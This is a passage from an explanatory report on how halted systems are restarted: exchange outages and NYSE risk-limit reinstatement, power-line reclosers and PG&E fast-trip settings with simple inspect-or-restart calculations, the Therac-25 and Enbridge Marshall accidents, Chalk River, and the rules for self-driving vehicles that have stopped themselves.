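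CME reopened without waiting for a full explanation. By the Sunday, CyrusOne said it had restored stable operations and added backup cooling. It did not say publicly until about a week after the reopening that workers had failed to follow the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). For the restart, it mattered more that the computers were cool enough to run and that traders knew which of their orders still existed.

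The decision to wait at the main site is harder to judge. Moving an exchange is also risky, because every broker has to connect to the other site, and a short outage over a holiday night would not have justified it. But throughout a long outage, the repair can seem close enough to make moving pointless. An exchange could guard against this by setting a deadline in advance and moving if the main site isn't running by then. Tokyo had used a similar deadline on the morning of its outage, when managers decided to call off the opening if engineers had not restored the market data by 8:30.

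Three European trade associations had already jointly urged stock exchanges in October 2025 to improve their procedures for outages, according to The TRADE's *CME Group markets remain halted* (2025).

### Who lets a single firm back in?

NYSE has offered its member firms automatic risk limits since 2020, under its Rule 7.19. They are optional, and work like trips for a single firm. One of them caps the total value of the firm's orders and trades in a day. If B is the value of its completed purchases, S the value of its completed sales and O the value of its open orders, the total is

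G = B + S + O

If a firm has bought $260 million of shares, sold $200 million of shares and has $50 million of open orders, its total is $510 million. This would exceed a $500 million limit, even though the purchases and sales largely offset each other. Adding purchases and sales makes sense because a faulty program can lose money by repeatedly buying high and selling low without building up a large holding. In 2024, NYSE added separate limits for open orders and for completed trades.

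Whoever sets the limit chooses what happens when the firm exceeds it. The exchange can send a warning, block new orders, or block new orders and cancel most waiting ones. A blocked firm can still cancel its own orders.

Under paragraph (g) of the rule, as printed in NYSE's *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC*, the exchange will not reinstate a trading firm after an automatic block unless the firm consents. The exchange also needs the consent of the clearing firm, the company that settles the trading firm's trades, if the trading firm has designated that this is required.

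The trading firm's consent matters, even though a blocked firm normally wants to return, because the exchange cannot see why the firm exceeded the limit. The firm may have had a busy day, or one of its programs may be out of control. If the exchange lifted the block after five minutes, such a program might start sending orders again before anyone had switched it off. The consent requirement means someone at the firm has to decide that it is ready. The rule does not specify who must decide or what they must find out first.

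A clearing firm acts as principal when it settles a trade, so it has to complete the trade even if the trading firm cannot pay. A trading firm that has just lost heavily may be tempted to keep trading to win the money back, and once its own money is gone, further losses fall on the clearing firm. Requiring the clearing firm's approval as well lets the company that would bear those losses refuse a restart. This is a more independent check than Salem's two supervisors could provide, since both worked for the reactor's owner.

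The weakness is that the trading firm decides whether its clearing firm must also approve its return. A clearing firm could presumably insist on this as a condition of doing business, but Rule 7.19 does not require it to. A firm that clears its own trades has no outside company to ask. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2024) presents the limits as helping firms manage their financial exposure. They supplement the controls that federal rules already require, and the firm remains responsible for complying with those rules.

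The clearing firm may have some control even without a formal right to consent. Completed trades stay in the day's total, so a reinstated firm could exceed the same limit again almost immediately. Unless cancelled orders have made enough room, someone has to raise the limit, which the rule allows during the day. If the trading firm has let its clearing firm set a limit too, the exchange enforces the stricter of the two, so the trading firm would need the clearing firm's help to do much more business that day. Raising a limit in order to resume also carries the risk discussed earlier with the alarm at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. A higher limit is reasonable if the firm was halted because of a busy day, but it would allow bigger losses if the cause was a program fault.

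A block on one firm can also affect how a share reopens. NYSE assigns shares to designated market makers, firms that help run its auctions and trade in them. A blocked market maker can still run an auction, but it cannot include its own orders until the exchange reinstates it.

### The European kill function

Under European Union Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill function" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client each order came from. The article on the kill function does not specify who must agree before the firm starts trading again.

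The same regulation is stricter about single orders that a firm's own controls have blocked. The firm may override a block only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk-management staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. That person is not the trader but works for the same firm and, unlike a clearing firm, would not bear its unpaid losses.

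The immediate purpose of requiring firms to trace orders to their source is to let them cancel the right ones, but tracing also helps with restarting. A firm that knows which algorithm went wrong can leave it off and resume with the others. Otherwise, it must keep them all off or risk restarting the faulty one.

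## When may a halted system restart without a human decision?

A halted system may reasonably restart by itself when the fault has probably gone and a failed restart would do little harm. Overhead power lines usually meet both conditions, so automatic switches turn them back on within seconds. But in dry, windy weather a spark from a faulty line can start a wildfire, so some utilities in the western United States turn off automatic restarts at such times and send people to check the line before restoring power.

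### Trip, wait, reclose, lock out

Most faults on overhead lines are temporary. Current may jump across an insulator during a thunderstorm, or an animal may touch the wire. Such faults do not recur if the power comes back after a short delay, according to ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook*. The fault creates an arc of electrically charged air that can keep conducting after the animal has gone, so the power must stay off long enough for the arc to die out.

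A recloser is an automatic circuit breaker that takes advantage of this. Wischkaemper, Benner and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Diagnosing Protection Anomalies on Distribution Systems*, describe a common setting that allows four trips:

1. The recloser detects the fault current, trips quickly and waits, perhaps for one second.
2. It recloses, which restores the power. If the fault has gone, the power stays on and customers notice only a brief interruption.
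3. If the fault is still there, the recloser trips quickly again, waits longer, perhaps 15 seconds, and recloses.
4. The third and fourth trips are slower. This gives a fuse further along the line time to blow and cut off only the faulty branch.
5. After the fourth trip, the recloser locks out, and the line stays dead until someone restores it.

Each wait is a timed halt, like the pause in a share's trading but much shorter. The reset and the restart happen together, which the rules for factory machinery generally forbid. Engineers still hold the restart authority, but they exercise it in advance by choosing the number of attempts and the length of the waits.

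Some studies found that as many as 90% of faults clear within three reclosing attempts. Wischkaemper and colleagues caution that even the most recent of these studies are decades old and may no longer hold. If the figure is roughly right, sending a crew after every trip would leave customers without power for hours, usually to look for a fault that had already cleared.

Reclosing also quickly tests whether the fault remains. The recloser applies power and trips again if the fault current returns. This is risky because, if the fault remains, each attempt sends fault current through the line and the substation transformer again, and may make a fallen wire live while someone is near it.

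### Why a second trip matters

A second trip is strong evidence that the fault is permanent. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 20% of faults are permanent and always cause another trip, while passing faults cause one only 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 faults, 200 are permanent and all of them trip the line again. Of the 800 passing faults, 40 do. The chance that a fault is permanent after a second trip is therefore

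200 / (200 + 40) ≈ 83%.

If repeat trips are independent of one another, only two of the 800 passing faults would cause a third trip, and the chance that the fault is permanent would rise to about 99%. Another attempt after a third trip is very unlikely to restore the power, although it may still help a fuse to isolate the right branch. After that attempt, there is little reason to delay locking out.

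The limit on attempts can fail. Researchers at Texas A&M University, who have recorded the current on hundreds of circuits, found twelve cases in which reclosers switched on and off dozens or hundreds of times. One did so about 320 times in 22 minutes, six months after doing it 740 times. Another operated 1,100 times. Wischkaemper and colleagues suspect a failed lock-out mechanism in an older, hydraulic type of recloser, which generally cannot report its operations. In most cases the utility did not know anything had happened. A system that restarts itself therefore needs a way to report how often it has restarted, preferably one that does not depend on the mechanism that counts the attempts.

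### Why California switches reclosing off

Each attempt to re-energize a power line that still has a fault risks another spark. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves northern and central California, introduced "fast-trip" settings in the summer of 2021, soon after a tree branch hit one of its lines and ignited the Dixie Fire, the second-largest fire in the state's history.

When fire risk is high, PG&E's settings cut power within a tenth of a second of detecting a fault and disable reclosing, the automatic restoration of power after a trip. According to *Fast Trip Settings Program* (2022), a comparison of utilities on the California Public Utilities Commission's website, PG&E does not test the line automatically and must patrol it before restoring power in steps. Customers on a section that crews have cleared can get power back before the whole line is cleared.

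The settings have prevented many fires. *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025) compared high-risk days before and after PG&E introduced them and estimated that they cut ignitions from trees and branches by 82% (95% confidence interval 67% to 90%). PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) gives a smaller reduction of about 58%, but that figure covers reportable ignitions of every kind in areas of high fire threat over the whole year. Neither figure separates the effect of tripping faster from that of not reclosing, so they do not show how much the restart rule contributes.

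PG&E also shuts lines down in advance when it forecasts extreme fire weather. CBS News' *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power across California amid fire concerns* (2026) reported that the company cut off nearly 70,000 customers this way in October 2026. Crews patrol the lines before restoring power because, even though nothing tripped, the wind may have damaged them while they were off. Over seven years and 31 planned shutoffs, PG&E counted 1,442 cases of damage or hazards that could have started a fire.

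### What the waiting costs

An ordinary recloser can restore power within a second or so, but the average customer affected by a fast-trip outage in 2025 waited 137 minutes. There were more than 8,600 fast-trip outages from 2022 to July 2025, according to Type Investigations' *Lights Out* (2025), and those in 2024 affected nearly a million customers.

The owner of a saloon in Groveland, near Yosemite National Park, told Type Investigations that he lost at least $60,000 over the Fourth of July weekend in 2023. Other harms are harder to measure in dollars. Barbara North, a woman in her eighties with lung disease, relies on an electric oxygen pump and has to switch to tanks that last eight hours each when the power fails.

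Warner and colleagues put the total at six to seven million customer-hours a year in 2022 and 2023. They valued lost electricity at rates from $3 per kilowatt-hour for an ordinary household to $100 for someone who depends on a medical device. With their assumptions about how much each group uses, the losses average about $14 per customer-hour and total $80 million to $100 million a year. Running the programme cost about another $150 million in 2022. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that these values are uncertain, but they still found fast-trip settings a much cheaper way to save buildings than burying lines or clearing more trees.

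### Inspect or restart?

The choice depends on five quantities:

- p is the chance that a live fault remains.
- L is the average loss if the system restarts with the fault still there.
- d is the chance that an inspection finds the fault.
- c is the cost of each hour of waiting.
- h is the number of hours the inspection takes.

Restarting at once costs p·L on average. Inspecting first costs c·h and leaves a smaller expected loss of p·(1 − d)·L, because the inspection may miss the fault. Inspecting is therefore cheaper when

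p·d·L > c·h

People should inspect a halted system before it restarts if the inspection is expected to prevent more loss than the delay would cause.

As an illustration, take a line in fire weather with p = 0.02, L = $50 million, d = 0.9, c = $20,000 and h = 6. The two sides are

0.02 × 0.9 × $50,000,000 = $900,000

6 × $20,000 = $120,000

The inspection is worth seven and a half times its cost, even though there is a 98% chance that the line has no live fault. Such patrols would not be a mistake just because most of them would find nothing.

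The invented numbers are plausible. At $14 per customer-hour, a waiting cost of $20,000 an hour corresponds to a line with a little over 1,400 customers. As for p, PG&E's *PSPS Update* (2021) reported that crews patrolled 3,200 miles of line after a planned shutoff and found at least four cases of damage or hazards that could have sparked a fire. That is one per 800 miles, or about 4% for a circuit with the average 33 miles of line in the high-risk area. But those patrols followed a windstorm, and the chance after a single fast trip could be quite different.

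In ordinary weather, L is far smaller. Suppose that reclosing onto a live fault does $30,000 of damage on average and that p is 20% after the first trip. An inspection would then prevent an expected loss of only $5,400, while waiting for it would still cost $120,000, so the recloser should try again.

After a second trip p is 83%, and the expected saving rises to $22,500. The simple rule would still favour restarting, but it assumes that a restart always avoids the wait. If the fault is permanent, the line will trip again and customers will have to wait for a crew anyway. Allowing for this, the condition becomes

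p·d·L > (1 − p)·c·h

The right-hand side is now only about $20,000, so it is better to stop and look. In the fire-weather example, p is small, so the correction hardly changes the answer.

### Faults that nobody has seen before

The calculation needs a value for p, and for a new kind of fault there may be no good way to get one. It is sometimes enough to ask how small p would have to be for a restart to make sense. In the fire-weather example the break-even value is

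p = c·h / (d·L) = 120,000 / 45,000,000 ≈ 0.27%,

or one in 375. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Salem's trip breakers, it would take about 1,125 restarts without meeting a live fault to show with 95% confidence that p was lower than that. A utility may have such a record for squirrels and branches, but it will not have one for a fault it has just encountered.

Some faults also don't fit the division into passing and permanent. Wischkaemper and colleagues describe a cable fitting that was slowly failing. Over six and a half months it produced 79 brief surges of current, each of which ended by itself. Three occurred while fast-trip settings were on, and each cut off power to 1,900 customers. In the surge they examined closely, the current had returned to normal before the recloser opened, so the patrol had nothing to find.

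A recloser would treat each of those surges as a passing fault, even though the fitting was getting worse. Counting trips over a few seconds cannot catch this kind of problem, so somebody has to compare trips over weeks or months. PG&E has a process for reviewing circuits with repeated outages, and recordings from Texas A&M's instruments can reveal a pattern that a crew driving along the line cannot see.

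Between 2022 and 2024, PG&E listed the cause of about 40% of its fast-trip outages as unknown. Some of these faults had presumably vanished, and some trips may have been false. But if crews are missing real faults, d is lower than it looks. With d at 0.1 instead of 0.9, the value of the inspection in the example falls from $900,000 to $100,000, which is less than the cost of waiting. The rule then favours restarting, even though the danger hasn't changed. This happens because the rule compares only restarting now with inspecting first, and a poor inspection makes inspecting first less useful without making it safe to restart. The utility may do better to find another way to inspect, or to leave the line off until the weather changes and L falls.

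### Losses without a clear limit

An average loss is hard to estimate when a few disasters account for most of it. In the fire records that Warner and colleagues used, about 0.5% of ignitions spread to 10,000 acres or more. If one of these large fires costs $10 billion, they add

0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million

to the average cost of an ignition. If the figure is $30 billion, they add $150 million. The Camp Fire of 2018, which killed 85 people, accounted for two-thirds of all the buildings lost to fires from PG&E's equipment between 2015 and 2023. Without that one fire in the data, L would look much smaller.

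A utility could still calculate with a range of values and inspect if any plausible value favours inspection. That works for power lines because a delay of a few hours is usually tolerable. It would be a poor guide where L has no credible upper limit, since any p above zero could then justify waiting forever. Someone would have to set the limit on acceptable risk by judgment rather than by formula.

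### Who pays for the wait?

The rule adds up costs as if one party bore them all. In California, customers bear most of the losses from a fast-trip outage and can recover them from PG&E only if it was negligent. PG&E bears much of the cost of a fire, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after wildfire liabilities of about $30 billion. It therefore has a strong reason to inspect thoroughly and a weaker one to inspect quickly. At Salem, waiting cost the owner money, so the owner had a stronger reason to restart quickly than to inspect thoroughly.

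The two groups overlap, because the rural customers who lose power are often the people whose homes would burn. Utilities have not always been too cautious, either. The Hamilton Project (2024), a policy research group, observed that most utilities had taken no visible basic precautions against starting wildfires unless they had already caused a costly one. A company that has never incurred L may treat it as close to zero.

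The CPUC has rules for planned shutoffs and has fined PG&E for handling them badly. It has no comparable rules for fast-trip outages and says it cannot regulate them in the same way because they happen automatically. Although the trip is automatic, PG&E decides how many crews to have ready and how soon a patrol starts, and a regulator could set standards for both.

So far the CPUC mainly requires PG&E to report the duration of every fast-trip outage, the cause if known, and its efforts to restore power within 60 minutes. PG&E's *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026) states that its 60-minute target was for responding to an outage, not for restoring power. Making PG&E compensate customers for each hour of waiting would put more of c and L on the same company. It would also give PG&E a reason to rush its patrols, so the regulator would have to check that crews were still finding the faults.

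## How does pressure to resume change the decision?

People under pressure to resume tend to accept a harmless explanation for a shutdown and restart the system before anyone has tested that explanation. The pressure can come from the cost of lost output, from habits formed during earlier false trips, or from customers and governments that need the system's output. Accident investigations describe such restarts in detail, but they rarely record how often hurried restarts did no harm.

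### One key to resume: the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Eleven were in use in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The machine had two kinds of automatic stop. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", which the software used for faults classed as less serious, the operator could press P to continue with the same settings. The operator could do this up to five times before having to reset the whole machine. A single key therefore both cleared the pause and restarted treatment, and nothing required the operator to find out what had gone wrong.

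Pauses were common, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The screen might show only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to these messages. Her training had also led her to believe that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

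On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after back surgery. The operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and quickly pressed return through the other entries, which were right. When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. A sheet attached to the machine explained the malfunction only as a "dose input 2" error. According to the display, the patient had received 6 of the 202 units she had requested. This looked like one of the usual underdoses, so she pressed P to resume treatment.

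The display was badly wrong. If the operator typed a correction fast enough, the software could mishandle it and turn the beam on at a dangerous strength. The dose reading was low, probably because the radiation exceeded what the monitors could measure. The first burst had felt to the patient like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the operator pressed P to resume treatment, and he felt another shock in his arm. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations gave a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the 180 his doctors had prescribed. He died of complications five months later.

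The operator had good reason to expect another harmless pause, but her experience could not show that pressing P was safe. Suppose an operator had seen 1,000 pauses without an injury. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Salem's trip breakers, that shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of pauses are dangerous. At 40 pauses a day, 0.3% would still mean

40 × 0.003 = 0.12 dangerous pauses a day,

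or one about every eight days.

Canada's radiation regulator had already objected to the one-key restart. In July 1985 an operator in Hamilton, Ontario, had pressed P four times while the display read "no dose", and an AECL technician later estimated that the patient received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. That November the regulator asked AECL to require a full reset after dose-rate faults. AECL instead reduced the number of one-key restarts from five to three. The operator at Tyler pressed the key only once, so even a limit of one would not have helped there.

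The clinic then made the same mistake more slowly. It took the machine out of use the day after the accident, but AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the clinic resumed treatment on 7 April without knowing the cause. Four days later the same operator made the same quick correction, the machine showed Malfunction 54 again, and another patient received a fatal overdose. This time the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, stopped using the machine at once and worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault.

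### Explaining away a leak: Marshall, Michigan, 2010

On the evening of 25 July 2010, controllers in Edmonton, Alberta, were shutting down Enbridge's Line 6B, the oil pipeline that burst near Marshall. The shutdown was scheduled, not an automatic trip, and they planned to leave the line off for ten hours to suit the delivery timetable. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed what followed in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

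The pipe burst at 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of the shutdown. The nearest pump station stopped automatically, but the controller was turning it off anyway and did not realise that anything had broken. Within five minutes he had several pressure alarms and a severe leak alarm from software that compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it.

The analyst who interpreted leak alarms blamed "column separation", a pocket of vapour in the pipe. A vapour pocket and a hole can trigger the same alarm, because in both cases the pipe contains less oil than it should. The alarm soon cleared, as leak alarms did whenever the flow stopped, and the controllers were no longer concerned.

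Column separation was a familiar explanation. Another analyst said it accounted for three of every five calls on a typical shift. But it usually occurs on high ground, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. Staff had attributed only three alarms on Line 6B to it in the previous year, none near Marshall.

In 1991, Enbridge controllers attributed signs of a rupture in Minnesota to column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into the broken pipe for more than an hour. The company then adopted what staff called the ten-minute rule, which required controllers to shut a line down if they could not explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes. After a suspected column separation, someone also had to check for a leak in the field, and only a designated supervisor could then permit a restart.

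The night shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. A leak alarm appeared eight minutes later, and after 20 minutes there was still almost no pressure beyond Marshall. The controller's superiors told him to keep pumping. One of them was using a draft procedure that started the ten-minute period only after the estimated time needed to refill the pipe, which he put at 20 minutes. They pumped for about an hour. By then oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,000 gallons had reached the far end since the restart. The controller told a colleague that the line had either drained or was leaking.

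Nobody went to check for a leak. The analyst told the on-call supervisor by phone that the leak alarm was false, because the software was unreliable when column separation was present. This reasoning was circular, since the alarm was a large part of the evidence for column separation. Calling the alarm false also affected who could authorize a restart. Enbridge's procedures required approval from a supervisor or regional manager to restart after a "valid" alarm, but no approval after a "false" one. The supervisor was involved anyway, but he relied on the analyst and told the shift to try again.

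The second restart, from 7:20 to 7:52, went no better than the first. "Something about this feels wrong," the controller said. Later that morning the next shift asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. He thought it unnecessary because the weather was perfect and anyone near a rupture would have smelled it and phoned. He also had no objection to a third start. Residents had been phoning the emergency services about the smell since the previous evening, but nobody had told Enbridge. A gas company worker called the control centre at 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after the rupture.

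The two restarts pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, or 81% of the 843,000 gallons released. The clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the NTSB's report.

In this case, lost output probably influenced the staff mainly through the schedule. The NTSB blamed poor teamwork, training and procedures, and a habit of exceeding the ten-minute limit. Controllers had the authority to stop the flow without fear of repercussions. But the line was due to restart and a terminal was waiting for oil, so the staff concentrated on getting the oil flowing.

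A check in the field would have been cheap. Enbridge put its lost revenue from the accident at $13.2 million, and the line did not return to service until September. That is at most about $360,000 a day, or $15,000 an hour. A three-hour check would then have cost about $45,000 in delay. According to a pipeline safety expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. Suppose that the check would find nine leaks in ten, and that restarting into a leak costs $10 million, a small fraction of the bill at Marshall. The expected saving is

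0.01 × 0.9 × $10,000,000 = $90,000,

which is twice the cost of waiting, even though the alarm was probably false.

### Do costlier outages make owners less careful?

American reactors offer a better test of whether the cost of lost output usually makes a system less safe, which two accidents cannot show. From the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete in electricity markets. An outage could now cost the owner more, because it could no longer rely on regulated prices to cover its costs. Public-interest groups had warned the NRC in 1997 that deregulation might lead owners to cut corners.

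Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that changed hands with those that did not. The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the sales as

(after − before, at reactors sold) − (after − before, at reactors not sold)

The second bracket removes changes that affected the whole industry. The measures of safety included fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation, and unplanned power changes that pointed to a malfunction. The reactors that changed owners became, if anything, safer, even though other researchers had found that their output rose by ten percentage points. Hausman suggests that owners with more to lose from a shutdown maintained their plants better.

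It is doubtful that the sales made reactors safer. Hausman describes the estimates as noisy because accidents and violations are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. Neither study found that the sales made reactors less safe.

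These studies also provide little evidence about restarts, because they mostly measure how often something goes wrong while a plant is running. An owner could rush every post-trip review and still do well on these measures, unless the haste led to another trip or an inspector caught it. The risk of a catastrophe was too small to measure directly. Hausman warns that the result depends on a regulator strong enough to shut an unsafe plant, and that it may not hold for a plant about to close, whose owner has less reason to pay for repairs.

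The design of a financial incentive may matter as much as its size. Some American states rewarded or penalised utilities according to how much their reactors produced. The NRC's *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1991) warns that a badly designed scheme could encourage a utility to start a reactor "before it is fully ready". The main concerns it raises are sharp thresholds and short measuring periods.

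Suppose a utility pays a large penalty if its reactor produces less than 70% of its maximum output over a year, and the reactor is heading for 69.8%. One extra day at full power adds

100 / 365 ≈ 0.27 percentage points,

which is enough to avoid the whole penalty. A manager deciding whether to finish a check or restart a day earlier would have a strong reason to restart. Averaged over three years, the same day adds only 0.09 points. The NRC recommended averages over several years and a broad neutral zone with neither reward nor penalty. It believed, however, that the existing schemes had little effect on safety.

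### Weakening the trip because restarting is slow

When restarts are slow, people also have a reason to prevent the trip. If a system trips n times a year, each stop lasts h hours and each hour costs c, the yearly cost is

n × h × c

A rule that doubles the length of each stop also doubles what the owner saves by avoiding a trip. The owner can avoid trips by fixing faults, but raising the trip setting or bypassing the safety device is often quicker.

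There are also good reasons to want fewer trips. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) points out that a reactor trip puts extreme stress on the plant's equipment. But a fall in the number of trips looks the same whether the owner has fixed the faults or made the protection less sensitive.

The steam-train crew near Wootton Bassett bypassed their brakes to avoid a slow restart. Enbridge's draft procedure similarly weakened the 10-minute rule. The shift lead added 20 minutes for refilling the pipe, which extended the limit to 30 minutes, and the controllers exceeded that too.

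Therac-25 operators complained that typing in a treatment plan took too long, so AECL let them copy existing values by pressing the return key. This made possible the quick typing that was a factor in several of the accidents.

The Therac-25 also shows why it is risky to tighten a restart rule without fixing the trips. If each of 40 faults in a day had required a full reset and five minutes of work, the clinic would have lost

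40 × 5 = 200 minutes,

or more than three hours of treatment. The regulator was right to want full resets, but staff would have been under great pressure to find a way round them unless AECL also made the machine stop less often.

A reactor's owner has less freedom to weaken the protection than a locomotive crew, who can do so with a valve in the cab, because the reactor's trip settings must keep it within the safety limits in its licence. That may be one reason costlier outages did not make American reactors measurably less safe. How often people weaken trips to avoid slow restarts is unknown, because those who do it rarely record it.

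### When staying shut did the harm: Chalk River, 2007

AECL also ran the NRU reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, a major source of the radioactive isotopes hospitals use for diagnosis. It shut the reactor on 19 November 2007 for four days of routine maintenance. As at Marshall, this was a planned stop, not a trip.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the country's nuclear regulator, then found that two cooling pumps were not connected to a backup power supply built to survive an earthquake. Its staff advised AECL not to restart, and AECL agreed to keep the reactor shut down while it did the work. According to an independent review published by the CNSC, the reactor's managers had not believed their licence required the connection. The review made 15 recommendations, including making licence requirements clearer (Dalton, 2008, *‘Lessons Learned’ Report Into NRU Shutdown Outlines 15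 Recommendations*).

Hospitals soon ran short of isotopes. Thousands of seriously ill patients in North America faced delayed diagnostic procedures, according to the cardiology magazine DAIC (2007). Health Imaging's *Reports* quotes a later inquiry's finding that some patients and doctors had to consider riskier or less accurate procedures.

Parliament overruled the regulator within a month of the shutdown. *An Act to permit the resumption and continuation of the operation* (2007) let AECL run the reactor for 120 days without meeting the licence conditions on the pumps. AECL could restart only if it was "satisfied that it is safe to do so". All parties in the House of Commons supported the law, and the prime minister said independent experts had assured him that the reactor could run safely. Linda Keen, the CNSC's president, objected that AECL would in effect be regulating itself, according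 to Nuclear Engineering International's *Regulatory bypass*. The reactor returned to service on 16 December.

The restart was defensible because the shortage was already affecting patients, while the missing connection mattered mainly if an earthquake cut the normal power. The reactor had also been running without the connection before the shutdown. Parliament limited the exemption to 120 days and to the conditions concerning the pumps, and kept the rest of the CNSC's authority in place. The weakness was that Parliament left AECL to judge safety, even though AECL's managers had misunderstood their own licence.

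World Nuclear News' *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top regulator* reported that the government removed Keen as president in January 2008, citing a loss of faith in her leadership. Her removal could make a later regulator more reluctant to keep an important reactor shut. A second source of isotopes would have relieved the pressure to restart, because no one would have had to choose between supplying patients and enforcing the licence.

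### Which counter-measures have evidence behind them?

The best evidence supports protection that still works when somebody restarts too soon. An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same software fault as the Therac-25, but it also had independent circuits that stopped the beam from coming on in a dangerous state. At the University of Chicago, students corrected entries in unusual ways that blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week, but nobody received an overdose. This is close to a controlled comparison of the hardware protection, because both machines had the same software fault. AECL later had to add hardware safeguards to the Therac-25.

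A time limit can also reduce the damage if people obey it. The two restarts at Marshall lasted 91 minutes in total and pumped an average of about 7,500 gallons a minute. If the controllers had stopped the first restart after ten minutes, it would have released about 75,000 gallons, or 11% of what the two restarts pumped. The rule also required a field check before another attempt, which would probably have found the oil. But staff had to enforce the limit themselves, and they had grown used to exceeding it. Equipment that stopped the pumps after ten minutes would have been harder to ignore, though controllers who could restart the pumps themselves would soon have learned to do so, as the Therac-25's operators did.

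Fresh reviewers sometimes see what the first team missed. At Marshall, a controller on the next shift looked through the earlier records, noticed the large pressure drop and told his shift lead at once. At Salem, the first breaker failure was found only because an outside team asked questions. However, the Marshall controller's discovery did not lead to a pipeline inspection, because the regional manager was not convinced. A reviewer in that position needs the power to order an inspection, or at least to block a restart until one is done.

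The evidence for training is less direct. The NTSB recommended that Enbridge train its control staff as teams twice a year. It took the idea from aviation, where crews practise questioning each other's decisions. Aviation has a good deal of research on such training, but this doesn't establish how well it would prevent a premature restart in a control room. Practice could also make a safe restart quicker without removing any checks. The Tokyo Stock Exchange hoped for a quicker restart when it planned regular drills with brokers after its 2020 outage.

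The NRC's proposals for gentler financial incentives are sensible but largely untested. To test them, researchers would need to know how long owners spent on each post-trip review, what they checked, and whether the same fault returned after the restart. Records of uneventful restarts would be as useful for this as accident reports.

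## How do self-driving vehicles that have stopped themselves get moving again?

A self-driving vehicle that has stopped itself may need a person's permission to move again, depending on where it is and why it stopped. In Germany, a qualified supervisor must investigate first, unless the stopped vehicle endangers traffic. European Union rules allow the vehicle's software to confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. In California, companies have mostly decided for themselves how to release a single car, but the state can take a whole fleet off the road. Any rule that relies on people is hard to apply when a hundred vehicles stop at once.

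### From the stop to the next move

A self-driving vehicle that cannot safely go on brings itself to a stable, stopped state called the *minimal risk condition*. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), Germany's Road Traffic Act as amended in May 2026, requires the vehicle to stop in the safest place possible and switch on its hazard lights. It must do this if, for example, a fault impairs its driving, its radio link fails or it reaches the edge of its approved area.

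It must also stop if it could continue only by breaking a traffic law. Suppose a delivery van is blocking the lane and the only way round is across a solid line. The Act then provides for these steps:

1. The vehicle stops and alerts its technical supervisor, a person who may be watching over it from a distance.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line, and sends data about the situation.
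3. The supervisor assesses the proposal. If the data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger traffic, the supervisor must release the vehicle.
4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

The supervisor must also contact any passengers immediately. If the software cannot handle the situation, the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre instead. The vehicle has to check it, and must stay in or return to the minimal risk condition if the manoeuvre would put anyone in danger. With S for the supervisor's release and V for the vehicle's own check, the condition for moving is

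S ∧ V

The vehicle is supposed to wait for permission before moving again, unlike a British train. The supervisor cannot force it to make a move it detects as dangerous.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in San Francisco and other American cities, has "fleet response" staff who answer questions from the driving software, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Answering a question gives the worker less control than steering the car, but the car may be unable to move until the worker answers.

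The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, also covers driving by hand after a stop. A vehicle that isn't also built for ordinary driving may go no faster than 6 km/h in this mode. A person outside the vehicle may steer it by remote control, but only within ten metres and in direct sight. At 6 km/h, moving a vehicle 100 metres out of the way takes a minute once somebody has reached it.

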